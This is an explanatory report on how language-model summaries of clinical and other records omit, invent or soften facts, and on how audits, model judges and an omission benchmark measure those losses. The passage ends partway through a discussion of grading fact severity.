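# Measuring what language models drop when they summarize clinical, incident and legal records

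## Records, summaries and the ways content is lost

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarize long documents. Hospitals and clinics use them for this every day, and researchers and companies are trying them on incident reports and legal files. The source record is the text being summarized, such as a patient's chart, the transcript of a consultation, an incident report or a case file. The summary is often all that the next person reads. A doctor with ten minutes before an appointment will not read years of notes to check whether the summary left something out.

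### Where summaries are in use

An ambient scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation. The clinician checks and signs the draft, which then enters the record, where other clinicians rely on it. In January 2026, England's health service urged providers to adopt such tools and published a register of 19 self-certified suppliers, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reported that 27 different scribes were in use there by August. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) studied 2,784 US hospitals that run record software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, and found that 1,744 (62.6%) had adopted a scribe by June 2025. The count includes every hospital whose parent system had at least begun to install one,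 so actual use was probably lower. Epic launched its own scribe for doctors in February 2026 and for nurses in March, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026).

Chart summaries draw on what is already in the record. Epic said its chart-summary feature was used over 16 million times a month in early 2026, nearly three times the figure for November 2025. Hughes (2026) reported in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first health system to go live, in August, with a newer Epic tool that summarizes patient information for outpatient visits. Some hospitals build their own tools, such as the University of Pennsylvania's *Chart Hero*, which was still in testing in January 2026. It searches notes, images and scanned documents and links its answers to their sources. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*,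 Yuksel (2025) counted 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations in the first five months after a European university hospital made an assistant available hospital-wide. Summarization had been among the most common tasks in the pilot.

A discharge summary goes to whoever looks after the patient next. Its least routine part is the brief hospital course, a narrative of the stay that the writer has to put together from all the notes of the admission. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 admissions to one academic medical center and found about 580 sentences of source notes for each narrative.

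Incident reports and case files raise the same problem outside the clinic. Staff file an incident report after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, and a safety analyst may have thousands to read. A case file holds the filings, evidence and rulings of a legal dispute. Figures on how widely people use language models to summarize these records are much scarcer than in medicine. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes a student who is testing language models on a legal task with a company. The student is concentrating on missing content because the company thinks that is the biggest problem.

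### One note and three flawed summaries

Suppose a nurse in an emergency department writes this note about an invented patient:

> Man, 58. Crushing chest pain for two hours, spreading to the left arm. First ECG normal. Type 2 diabetes, takes metformin. Allergic to aspirin: throat swelling. Lives alone.

An ECG is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The note contains eight facts: the man's age and sex, the crushing pain, how long it has lasted, where it spreads, the normal ECG, the diabetes and its treatment, the allergy, and his living alone. It doesn't include a physical examination because nobody has done one yet. Here are three summaries for the doctor who is about to treat him.

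| Summary | Text | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A | Man, 58, with type 2 diabetes (metformin). Two hours of crushing chest pain spreading to the left arm. First ECG normal. | Omission: no aspirin allergy |
| B | Man, 58, with type 2 diabetes (metformin). Two hours of crushing chest pain spreading to the left arm. First ECG normal. Lungs clear on examination. Allergic to aspirin (throat swelling). | Commission: an examination that never took place |
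| C | Man, 58, with type 2 diabetes (metformin). Two hours of chest discomfort spreading to the left arm. First ECG normal. Allergic to aspirin (throat swelling). | Softening: "crushing chest pain" has become "chest discomfort" |

An omission is a fact in the source record that the summary should contain but does not. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor working from summary A might give it to this patient, whose throat swells when he takes it. A commission is content that the summary adds or alters. Commissions include hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the source. Softening states a fact as less severe or less urgent than it is in the source record. Softening is also an alteration, and some studies count it as hallucination. It needs its own name because the fact is still present, so a checker who asks only whether the summary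 mentions the patient's chest symptoms will pass summary C.

All three have real counterparts. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego who tried Epic's chart summaries in August and September 2024. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023, a model several generations old by now. One physician pointed out that a summary did not mention a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarized notes did. Another saw that a cardiology note had graded a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "Severe", while the summary had it as moderate. (The paper's discussion reverses the direction of that change, but the physician's comment is plain.)

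*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest cases of errors of commission. It is a census of the notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations. Two of the three products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician says that this is the point for an examination and that it is impossible by phone, but the resulting note has an examination section describing the patient's rash.

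Dropping a word counts as a commission rather than an omission when it makes the remaining statement false. Stanciuc describes a patient in England who was told of demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, because the scribe had dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination". The same article describes a plain omission, in which the summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

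Whether a summary has omitted something also depends on what counts as the source record. The San Diego tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) for input and output together, and one physician complained that it had summarized just two notes. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (CT Lin, 2026), a physician's notes on a talk, describes a similar tool at Hartford that worked mainly from clinical notes. For one patient with weight loss, the tool did not have access to a radiology study showing a lung mass. Its summary may have omitted nothing from the notes the model received, but it lacked perhaps the most important fact in the chart. The clinician is misinformed either way, but unless evaluators define the source record, they cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the input the hospital gave it.

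### Why an omission depends on the reader

Summaries are meant to leave things out. Lin and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare every sentence in the notes of their 5,000 admissions with the hospital course that clinicians had written. The model labelled 63.5% of the sentences as having no counterpart in the hospital course and only 5.9% as appearing there directly. The rest related to something in the hospital course but added a detail the clinician had left out. The labels are rough, since the model agreed only moderately with two clinicians who labelled a sample, but the proportions leave little doubt that an ordinary, human-written summary omits most of the record.

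So a missing detail is not necessarily an error. Reiter argues that what a text must contain depends on its purpose and on what matters to its user, and that unimportant detail can make it less useful. All three summaries of the chest-pain note leave out that the man lives alone. Leaving this out is right for a doctor deciding on treatment in the next few minutes, but the same summary has an omission for a nurse deciding whether he can go home tonight, because nobody will be there if the pain comes back.

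Hospitals have run into this with tools already in use. According to Lin, inpatient teams at Hartford were delighted with the chart summaries, and the draft hospital course was just what they wanted. Outpatient clinicians soon stopped using the same feature. They found it incomplete and less relevant rather than wrong, and Hartford shelved the outpatient version. Kahl and colleagues suspect that using one fixed prompt everywhere caused some of the missing information in San Diego, since emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things in a chart. KLAS Research, which studies how health workers use their software, finds that nurses use summaries of a shift or a hospital stay, while allied health professionals use summaries of a patient's history. Patients also read the notes, and the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*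 (2026) warns that their own stories may disappear from them.

Lin and colleagues define omissions using two measures, salience and coverage. Salience is the probability that a clinician, given the whole record, would include a fact in the summary. Coverage is how fully the summary conveys that fact, scored as 0 (absent), 1 (indirectly reflected) or 2 (directly stated). An omission is a fact with high salience and a coverage of 0. An evaluator can judge coverage by comparing the summary with the record, but judging salience requires deciding what the reader needs, and qualified people differ on that. When two board-certified clinicians reviewed 250 candidate omissions from the study's detector, at least one confirmed 141, but both confirmed only 71.

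In other words, the two clinicians disagreed about half of those omissions. Any published count therefore depends on someone's decision about what belonged in the summary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) partly avoid this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* by testing whether facts established in a consultation appear in the note. They acknowledge that this standard is stricter than good clinical practice, because a concise note can properly leave out some of those facts.

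### Why an omission is hard to notice

A doctor who doubts the words "Lungs clear on examination" in summary B knows to look for an examination in the nurse's note, and will find none. Sometimes a reader doesn't even need the source record. Anyone who knows that a consultation took place by telephone can tell that a physical examination reported in its summary was invented.

Summary A gives the doctor no such starting point, because every sentence in it is true. To find the flaw, the doctor has to already suspect an allergy or compare the summary with the original note. That comparison is easy with eight facts, but with 580 sentences the doctor has to redo the reading that the summary was meant to save and decide which of the missing sentences mattered. A softened fact is an intermediate case. Summary C contains a phrase to check, but a reader who looks up "chest discomfort" and finds chest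 pain may well accept the summary's wording.

Links from a summary to its sources, as in Chart Hero, let a reader check the statements in the summary but don't show which facts are missing. A template with a fixed line for allergies makes an omission there visible as a blank, but this only works for facts that somebody thought to give a line. Patients were in the room, so they can sometimes catch what clinicians miss. Healthwatch England produced *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) after patients told the watchdog's local branches that scribes were putting errors into their records. Patient review is a weaker check on a chart summary covering years of care, and it is impossible when the patient never sees the text.

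Researchers have also given omission less attention than hallucination. Reiter searched the 2025 papers of ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on language technology. At ACL he found 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission", and at EMNLP the figures were 64 and 1. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but the gap is very wide, and Reiter suspects it exists partly because omissions are hard to detect.

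### Reference summaries, model judges and what they have to answer

Attempts to measure these losses often use a reference summary, which is a human-written summary of the same record that evaluators treat as the standard for scoring a generated one. It shows what one competent writer chose to keep, but it can have gaps too. A hospital also has no reference summary for a new patient, because that is the document it asked the software to write.

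A model judge is a language model prompted to compare a summary with its source record and report errors. Judges are cheap enough to run on every note, but Fox and colleagues found them far worse at noticing missing facts than added ones.

Anyone who relies on machine-written summaries needs to know how much of the source record is missing, whether the missing details tend to be rare or alarming, and which evaluations detect the omissions. A count of missing facts doesn't show which ones are missing. A summarizer that always dropped "lives alone" from the chest-pain note and one that always dropped the aspirin allergy would each lose one fact in eight, and an evaluation that could not detect missing facts would give both full marks.

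## Counting omissions by expert review

The most direct way to count omissions is to have clinicians compare summaries with their source records and mark what is missing. Such audits have reported omission figures of 3.45%, 18%, 47% and 86.3%. Nobody can rank products by these figures, because the auditors counted different things.

### Unit, reviewer and standard

Auditors can measure omissions in several ways, and a headline figure rarely shows which one they chose. They can report the share of source sentences missing from a summary, the share of important facts missing, the share of summaries with at least one omission, or omissions as a share of all errors.

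The choice of reviewer also affects which omissions are counted. Doctors who review the notes of their own consultations know what mattered about each patient, but they work from memory and can't report an omitted detail that they have also forgotten. An outside clinician with a transcript can check every line but has to guess how much of it the treating doctor would have wanted in the note.

Reviewers also need a standard for when a missing detail counts as an error. They might mark every missing detail they consider relevant, every one they would have included themselves, or only those that no reasonable colleague would defend leaving out.

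A hypothetical consultation shows how much the choice of unit can change the result. Suppose the conversation runs to 60 sentences, and clinicians agree that it establishes 25 core facts that any note should include. A scribe's note omits two of those facts, each stated in one sentence, and invents one other.

| Unit | Calculation | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the source record | 2 of 60 | 3.3% |
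| Core facts | 2 of 25 | 8% |
| All errors in the note | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Notes with at least one omission | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All four rates are correct, but each can mislead. The sentence rate depends on how much people talk. Another 60 sentences of small talk would have halved it without changing the note. The share of errors depends on what else went wrong. If the scribe had invented eight facts instead of one, omissions would have fallen from 67% of errors to 20%, even though the note would have been much worse. In the note rate, a note that lost one fact counts the same as a note that lost ten. The fact rate comes closest to what a reader needs to know, but clinicians first have to agree on the list of core facts, which is slow.

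### From a rate per sentence to a rate per note

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check 450 machine-written consultation notes containing 12,999 sentences. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Because a transcript usually has many more sentences than its note, the omitted sentences outnumber the hallucinated ones by more than the ratio of the two percentages. The journal received the paper in August 2024, so the software is at least that old. All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London vendor of clinical AI.

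An omission rate of 3.45% per sentence can leave most notes incomplete, because a consultation contains many sentences. If each sentence is omitted with probability p, independently of the others, then the note for a transcript of n sentences has at least one omission with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 60 sentences at 3.45%, that probability is 1 − 0.9655⁶⁰, or 88%, and the average note would lack about two sentences' worth of content.

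The independence assumption is wrong, though. A patient may take four sentences to describe a reaction to penicillin, and a note that omits the reaction drops all four. If the 60 sentences formed 15 blocks of four that were kept or dropped together, the omission rate per sentence would still be 3.45%, but the chance of at least one omission would fall to 41%. Omissions also cluster because some consultations are harder to record than others.

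*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), by Biro and colleagues, provides evidence of such bunching. Medical residents and researchers read scripts of 11 real outpatient visits aloud to two commercial scribes. The residents then found 127 errors of all kinds in the 44 draft notes, or 2.9 per note. Errors scattered at random at that rate would have affected about 94% of the notes, but only 70% had any. For a given average, bunching lowers the share of notes with an error, so the 88% is closer to a ceiling than to an estimate, and an auditor who wants the actual share has to count the affected notes.

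### What clinicians found

The 47% figure comes from such a count in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025). The study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to summarize the emergency clinician's note from each of 100 emergency department visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Two emergency medicine residents independently compared every summary with the note, section by section, and counted an omission when the summary lacked information they considered relevant.

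They found at least one omission in 47 summaries, at least one hallucination in 42 and at least one inaccuracy in 10. Only 33 had no error. The hallucination figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the model most often hallucinated by filling in words that were blacked out in the researchers' data to protect patients' identities. This problem does not inflate the omission figure. The older GPT-3.5 had inaccuracies in 36% of its summaries and omissions in 50%, so the newer model was much more accurate but left out relevant facts nearly as often.

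Most of the omissions looked harmless. A senior emergency physician scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the omissions averaged 0.67, slightly above the 0.57 for all errors. Two omissions scored 4, the level for potential permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for a suspected stroke, and another left out the patient's eye pressure measurement. An average near zero therefore gives little reassurance to a hospital that will produce many thousands of summaries, and this average is based on only one physician's scores.

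The two San Francisco residents initially agreed on 91.9% of their omission judgements, compared with roughly 50% for the two clinicians in Lin and colleagues' study. These rates are not directly comparable, because Lin's clinicians reviewed only suspected omissions, while the residents also judged every section in which nothing was missing. Even the worst section, the physical examination, had an omission in only 20% of GPT-4's summaries, and two reviewers who rarely mark an omission will agree most of the time.

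*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a trial of an AI scribe at UC Davis Health in July and August 2024. The 31 physicians in the trial reviewed 356 draft notes of their own visits. For each draft, they were asked whether it omitted anything they would have included if they had written the note without the software. They reported an omission in 64 notes (18%) and a hallucination in 41. In seven notes, they rated the omission 4 or 5 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. One draft left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed, and another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

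This standard raises the count of omissions because it includes anything the doctor would have written, important or not, but the review method lowers it. The physicians typically reviewed a note about four hours after the visit, without a transcript, and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the survey. They were also volunteers, and most reviewed fewer notes than the organizers had requested. The 18% is probably an undercount, but nobody can tell how much of the gap between it and 47% comes from the physicians' memory and how much from the software or the type of record.

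The share of errors that are omissions is even harder to interpret, because it also depends on how many other errors there are. In the audit by Biro and colleagues, omissions made up 83% of product A's errors (55 of 66) and 54% of product B's (33 of 61). Product B omitted less, with 1.5 omissions per note against 2.5, but its share was also lower because its notes contained 15 pieces of irrelevant or misplaced text, against four in product A's. If product B's notes had also contained only four, its omission share would have been 66%. Fox and colleagues cite two further audits in which omissions were 76.3% and 86.3% of errors, the higher figure from a 2024 test of ChatGPT-4. Omission is the most common error in nearly every human-reviewed audit, and this pattern is more informative than any of the percentages.

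In the San Diego trial of Epic's chart summaries, Kahl and colleagues sorted physicians' free-text comments on 147 summaries. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors five times, and another 27 comments concerned the tool's limit on input. The nine-to-one ratio is good evidence of what bothered these ten physicians. But the counts don't give an omission rate or the share of errors that were omissions, because the physicians commented on whatever struck them and could report a missing fact only if they knew of it.

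| Audit | Software | Reviewers | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Consultation notes, August 2024 or earlier | 50 doctors | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Two residents per summary | 47% of summaries |
| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes, August 2024 or earlier | Residents who had read the script aloud | 83% and 54% of errors |
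| Taylor and colleagues | One commercial scribe, July–August 2024 | The patient's own physician | 18% of notes |
| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Ten physicians | 46 mentions in comments on 147 summaries |

Every system in the table dates from 2024 or earlier. These figures describe products that hospitals have since updated or replaced.

### The August 2026 census of three scribes

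The newest large audit is the census by Fox and colleagues, which covers 565 notes of recorded, simulated or scripted consultations. They generated most of the notes in August 2026 and the rest in June. Language models did nearly all the reviewing, and clinicians checked samples. Claude Opus 5 reviewed every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error each time in eleven of the reviews and for any other errors in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pass on. Opus 5 and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each candidate, and a third model settled their disagreements.

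The panel upheld 618 errors, which affected 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The scribes had no access to patient records, so some of the errors involved names, sexes and dates that a hospital's system might have supplied. Without those errors, the rate is 24.8%. The rate also depends on the mix of consultations, and ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% across the four sets the researchers combined.

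Fox and colleagues then tested their own method by having Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, changing only the instruction. The original, strict instruction was to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible. The new, lenient one was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an error |
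|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of candidates upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. A buyer told that one scribe makes errors in 28% of its notes and another in 97% could be comparing two reviews of the same notes. Switching to GPT-5.5 under the same strict instruction roughly doubled the rate per note. Two vendors' research teams, cited by Fox and colleagues, saw similar effects with their own products. One team's measured error rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when it accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported by the conversation.

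Clinicians' judgements don't settle which standard is right. A physician author upheld 20 of 21 errors from the panel's list, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 candidates that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. This suggests the strict standard misses many real errors. It could also mean that clinicians tend to accept any error a checker proposes, since the two rejected only one of the 46 items they saw.

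Under the strict standard, the panel upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabricated content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. Whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgement and easy to contest. The panel also rejected an omission if the note mentioned the fact anywhere else, even in a section where a doctor would not look for it. This explained 10 of 40 rejections that the researchers examined.

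Omissions therefore make up only 23.1% of the census's errors, against 54% to 86% in the audits by human reviewers. This is not evidence that the scribes of 2026 omit less than earlier ones, because omission would have been the largest category if the panel had upheld omissions as readily as fabrications. The census found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% of notes that Taylor and colleagues found. The match may well be a coincidence, since the census used models instructed to refute reported errors, while Taylor and colleagues relied on doctors' memories.

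The researchers who ran the census work for Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. Their finding that error rates mean little without a documented evaluation method suits the company's business. They used none of Composo's products in the study, and they published their prompts, the models' verdicts and all 618 errors so that others can repeat the procedure. They withheld the scribes' names and the text of the notes, so outsiders cannot check the results for any one product.

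### Comparison with human-written notes

Clinicians also leave things out, so a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to know whether it omits more than they do. The census and the audits by Williams, Biro and Taylor contain no clinician-written notes. Other studies have compared the two directly, with conflicting results.

*Rapid evaluation of artificial intelligence technology used for ambient dictation in primary care* (Reddy, Gunnink and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, April 2026) compared notes written by 11 commercial AI scribes and 18 human note-takers from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them, using a modified version of the PDQI-9, a questionnaire that covers qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization. The AI scribes scored lower than the humans on every quality. The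 widest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Thoroughness, the quality closest to omission, was one of the scribes' weakest areas, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

Poor audio explains part of this. According to NEJM Clinician, speakers had accents in two of the visits, one visit had background noise, and in one both speakers wore masks. The Hospitalist reported that the scribes struggled most with the noise and the masks. The questionnaire can also give inconsistent scores. In a 2017 study of 220 emergency department notes, which Fox and colleagues cite, two ratings of the same note on the original version barely correlated (r = 0.07). Using six raters per note reduces that problem, and random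 disagreement is unlikely to produce a 23-point gap.

Software has done better with discharge summaries. *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026) compared 645 summaries by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with 649 that London clinicians had written for other patients. Twelve doctors reviewed the summaries without knowing who wrote them. They would have signed 92% of the model's summaries with minor changes at most, compared with 70% of the clinicians', according to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that reviewers scored the potential harm from missing or incorrect information at 3 or higher in 26.2% of the model's summaries and 45.1% of the clinicians'. Because that score combines missing and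 incorrect information, it can't be used to tell whether the model or the clinicians omitted more.

A study at Stony Brook University in New York assessed omissions and potential harm separately, as Spangler (2026) reported in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*. Reviewers compared summaries of 60 long hospital stays by GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, with physicians' summaries of the same stays. They preferred the model's summaries 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in them, but no significant difference in potential harm. The additional facts that the physicians left out may have been mostly minor, or 60 cases may be too few to reveal a difference in rare, serious omissions.

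Overall scores can conceal a difference in completeness. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing who or what had written each one. The total scores were equal, but the AI-generated summaries scored lower for completeness, with a median of 4.5 out of 5 against 5, and half a point higher for conciseness. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), which covered 100 hospital stays at UCSF, found similar overall quality but more errors in the AI-generated summaries.

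Reviewers also differ in how much weight they give to omissions. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, one reviewer chose the model's summary because it contained no invented medical history, adding that "accuracy matters even if incomplete". Another rejected a physician's summary because it left out a history of abnormal heart rhythm that might have explained a fall. Both count as votes for the model in a preference score, although only the second concerns an omission by the physician.

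The human-written documents differ between the studies as much as the software does. The note-takers in the Annals study wrote up a recording of one visit. The London summaries came from routine work, in which doctors summarize a whole stay from notes by many people, and the reviewers would have sent nearly a third of them back for more than minor changes. A tool can do better than those summaries and still omit a great deal. The opposite results may therefore reflect differences between the two tasks more than differences between the models, especially as GPT-4o mini was neither large nor new.

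Physicians also know things that the record doesn't contain. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) broke physician-written discharge summaries into 33,522 facts and found support in the earlier record for only 18.8% of them. The rest were not necessarily wrong, since they could include decisions made on the day of discharge, conversations with the patient and follow-up plans that nobody had yet written down. A model working from the record has no access to such facts. A reviewer who checks the model's and the physician's summaries against that record won't count them as omissions by the model, and may mark them as unsupported statements by the physician.

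## Building an answer key and grading the facts in it

Without an answer key, each reviewer has to decide again for every summary which facts it should have included. Writing the key before scoring begins settles this once for all reviewers. The key should also grade each fact by severity, because omitting an aspirin allergy is worse than omitting a preference for morning appointments.

### Why a clinician's note is a poor answer key

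The obvious answer key is a clinician's note on the same consultation. Two public collections include such notes. PriMock57 contains mock consultations between British clinicians and actors playing patients, and ACI-Bench contains simulated American clinic visits.

Fox and colleagues tested these notes as answer keys while building the benchmark for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026). They had a language model compare 98 reference notes with their transcripts and told it to accept any valid paraphrase. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

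| Material discrepancy | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the note | 310 | 185 |
| Note contradicts the transcript | 139 | 57 |
| Statement without support in the transcript | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertainty hardened into fact | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |

In one example of hardened uncertainty, the clinician tells the patient "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note records a definite diagnosis.

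The finding that every note failed means little by itself, because a single model audited the notes under a strict rule. PriMock57's notes are also terse by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. But brevity doesn't justify the other three kinds of discrepancy, which still average almost five per note in PriMock57 and three in ACI-Bench.

A faulty key makes some scores too high and others too low. If a clinician's reference for the chest-pain patient had left out the aspirin allergy, summary A would lose no marks for omitting it too, and a summary that mentioned the allergy might lose marks for adding a fact not in the key.

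Alternatively, clinicians can define the key facts themselves, as in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), where a jury of language models then checks summaries for those facts. Clinicians are best placed to decide which facts belong in the key, but this approach takes up their time for every new record. Fox and colleagues instead had models build the key from the transcript and had people check samples of it.

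### Extracting the facts

A model first writes a fact sheet from the transcript, without seeing the clinician's note, so gaps in the note can't carry over into the sheet. The sheet lists every fact a complete note has to include, one fact per item, each with a supporting quotation of up to 25 words. It also lists wrong claims a scribe might plausibly make and moments in the conversation a scribe could easily get wrong. The sheet has to preserve any ambiguity in the transcript.

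Three more model calls check the sheet. One checks that the transcript supports every item, another looks for trivia and missing important facts, and the last looks for anything that could only have come from outside the transcript. A serious fault triggers one revision, and the researchers discard the sheet if a serious fault remains. Their first set of instructions produced sheets that failed this test for 19 of the 57 PriMock57 consultations, partly because the model had turned garbled speech recognition output into definite facts. They rewrote the instructions, removed a misleading header from the transcripts and allowed themselves to delete disputed items from the list of wrong claims. These changes reduced the number of discarded sheets to four.

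To test the extraction, Fox and colleagues used 30 consultations they had scripted, each with a human-written fact sheet. In the 27 whose model-written sheets passed the critics, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human sheets (99.4%). Scripts are cleaner than recordings, so this is probably the best case. The model's sheets were also longer, averaging 42.4 required facts against 24.1 on the human sheets, and a longer list is more likely to contain any given fact. The researchers therefore had a model separate core facts, without which a competent clinician would call the note deficient, from contextual ones. The core lists averaged between 24.8 and 32.6 facts, depending on the source of the consultation.

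Next, a model turns the clinician's reference note into a clean one. It lists the discrepancies between the note and the transcript, then corrects the material ones with as few edits as it can, keeping the clinician's structure and style. The average PriMock57 note needed 18.7 edits. After up to two rounds of repair, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check. The researchers kept these notes and recorded which ones had failed. A note that passes is complete only relative to its fact sheet, so it can still omit facts from the transcript. For example, one clean note omits the patient's age, which the transcript gives as 74.

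### Removing one fact and checking that it is gone

Testing whether a checker can spot an omission requires a pair of notes that differ by one fact. Deleting one mention of a fact may not remove it from the note, because clinical notes repeat themselves. A finding may appear under the examination and again in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. A model mapped 1,791 facts in the clean notes and found 574 of them (32%) in more than one place. Among the critical details that a scribe could easily get wrong, the share was 51.6%.

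The researchers deleted facts in two ways. A complete removal takes out every statement of the fact, while a partial removal takes out the main statement but leaves another mention. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the edited notes, and a further model call settled disagreements. For a complete removal, the models had to confirm that the fact was gone, that the deleted words had all stated that fact, that no other fact was lost, and that the note still read naturally.

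Only 71 of 126 complete removals passed, compared with 114 of 151 partial ones. Of the 55 complete removals that failed, some for more than one reason, 29 left part of the fact behind and 28 left a note that had visibly been cut. In an earlier attempt of this kind, the impression at the end of the note still read "No clinical signs of pulmonary oedema today", which preserved part of the deleted fact. Badly chosen targets caused some of the other failures. For example, "Past surgical and medical history" covers several facts, so no single deletion removes it cleanly. A physician among the authors reviewed six of the rejected pairs, including both complete and partial removals, and agreed with every rejection, but six pairs are too few to rule out anything but gross error.

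A surviving trace is what remains of a removed fact. Suppose the chest-pain patient's full note has an allergy section reading "Aspirin: throat swelling" and a plan reading "clopidogrel instead of aspirin because of allergy". If an editor cuts the allergy section to "reports a past reaction" and removes the reason from the plan, a fragment of the fact survives. If the editor deletes the allergy entry but leaves the plan alone, the plan remains as a restatement of the allergy.

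The finished benchmark, OmissionBench, has 500 pairs from 117 consultations. Each pair is a clean note and a copy with one error, which is an omission in 298 pairs and a commission in 202. The researchers set aside five omission pairs because they had used the same consultations for development, leaving 293.

| What survives of the fact | Critical | Supporting | Peripheral | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
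| Nothing | 85 | 36 | 29 | 150 |
| A fragment | 44 | 34 | 8 | 86 |
| A restatement | 22 | 33 | 2 | 57 |
| All | 151 | 103 | 39 | 293 |

All the commission pairs come from an earlier build, but most of the omission pairs are new. Comparing how well a judge finds the two kinds of error therefore partly compares two construction methods.

Fox and colleagues built 61 restatement pairs, in which one mention of a fact is deleted but the note still states it elsewhere. A clinician could object that such a note has omitted nothing. Fox and colleagues answer that in 55 of the pairs, the surviving mention is under a different heading from the deleted one, so a doctor who checks only the allergy section would miss an allergy mentioned elsewhere. But in 37 of the 61, the surviving mention is in the assessment and plan, probably the part of a note that busy readers are most likely to read. These are the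 mildest omissions in the set, and a rate that pools them with complete removals hides the difference.

### Whether the key asks for too much

A broader objection to the whole method is that a concise note will lose marks for leaving out things that a sensible doctor would leave out.

Fox and colleagues concede this, but say they chose the standard because a checker can verify whether a fact made it from transcript to note, whereas the adequacy of a note is a matter of opinion. They also say the core lists limit the excess. In the consultations that have both lists, the core list averages 32.6 facts and the human list 24.1. Yet the researchers found only 13 core facts missing from the human lists across all 30 consultations, so much of the extra length probably comes from dividing the same content into smaller facts.

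The reply is convincing for the benchmark's main purpose, which is to test whether a judge can notice that a fact is missing. That test only requires that one version of the note is known to contain the fact and the other is known not to. The reply is less convincing as a defence of using the same fact sheets to calculate a scribe's omission rate, because then every listed fact has to be one that the note needed. No clinician outside the project has confirmed that losing these facts makes a note deficient, and Fox and colleagues call this their main unresolved question of validity.

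### Grading importance with a written rubric

Severity grades reduce the problem because an evaluator can set aside minor losses and look only at those that could hurt someone. This works only if different graders give the same fact roughly the same grade.

Left to their own judgement, language models don't. Two successive models from one company graded the same 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral, and matched on 66% of them. That sounds respectable, but two graders who both call most things critical will often match by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

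κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

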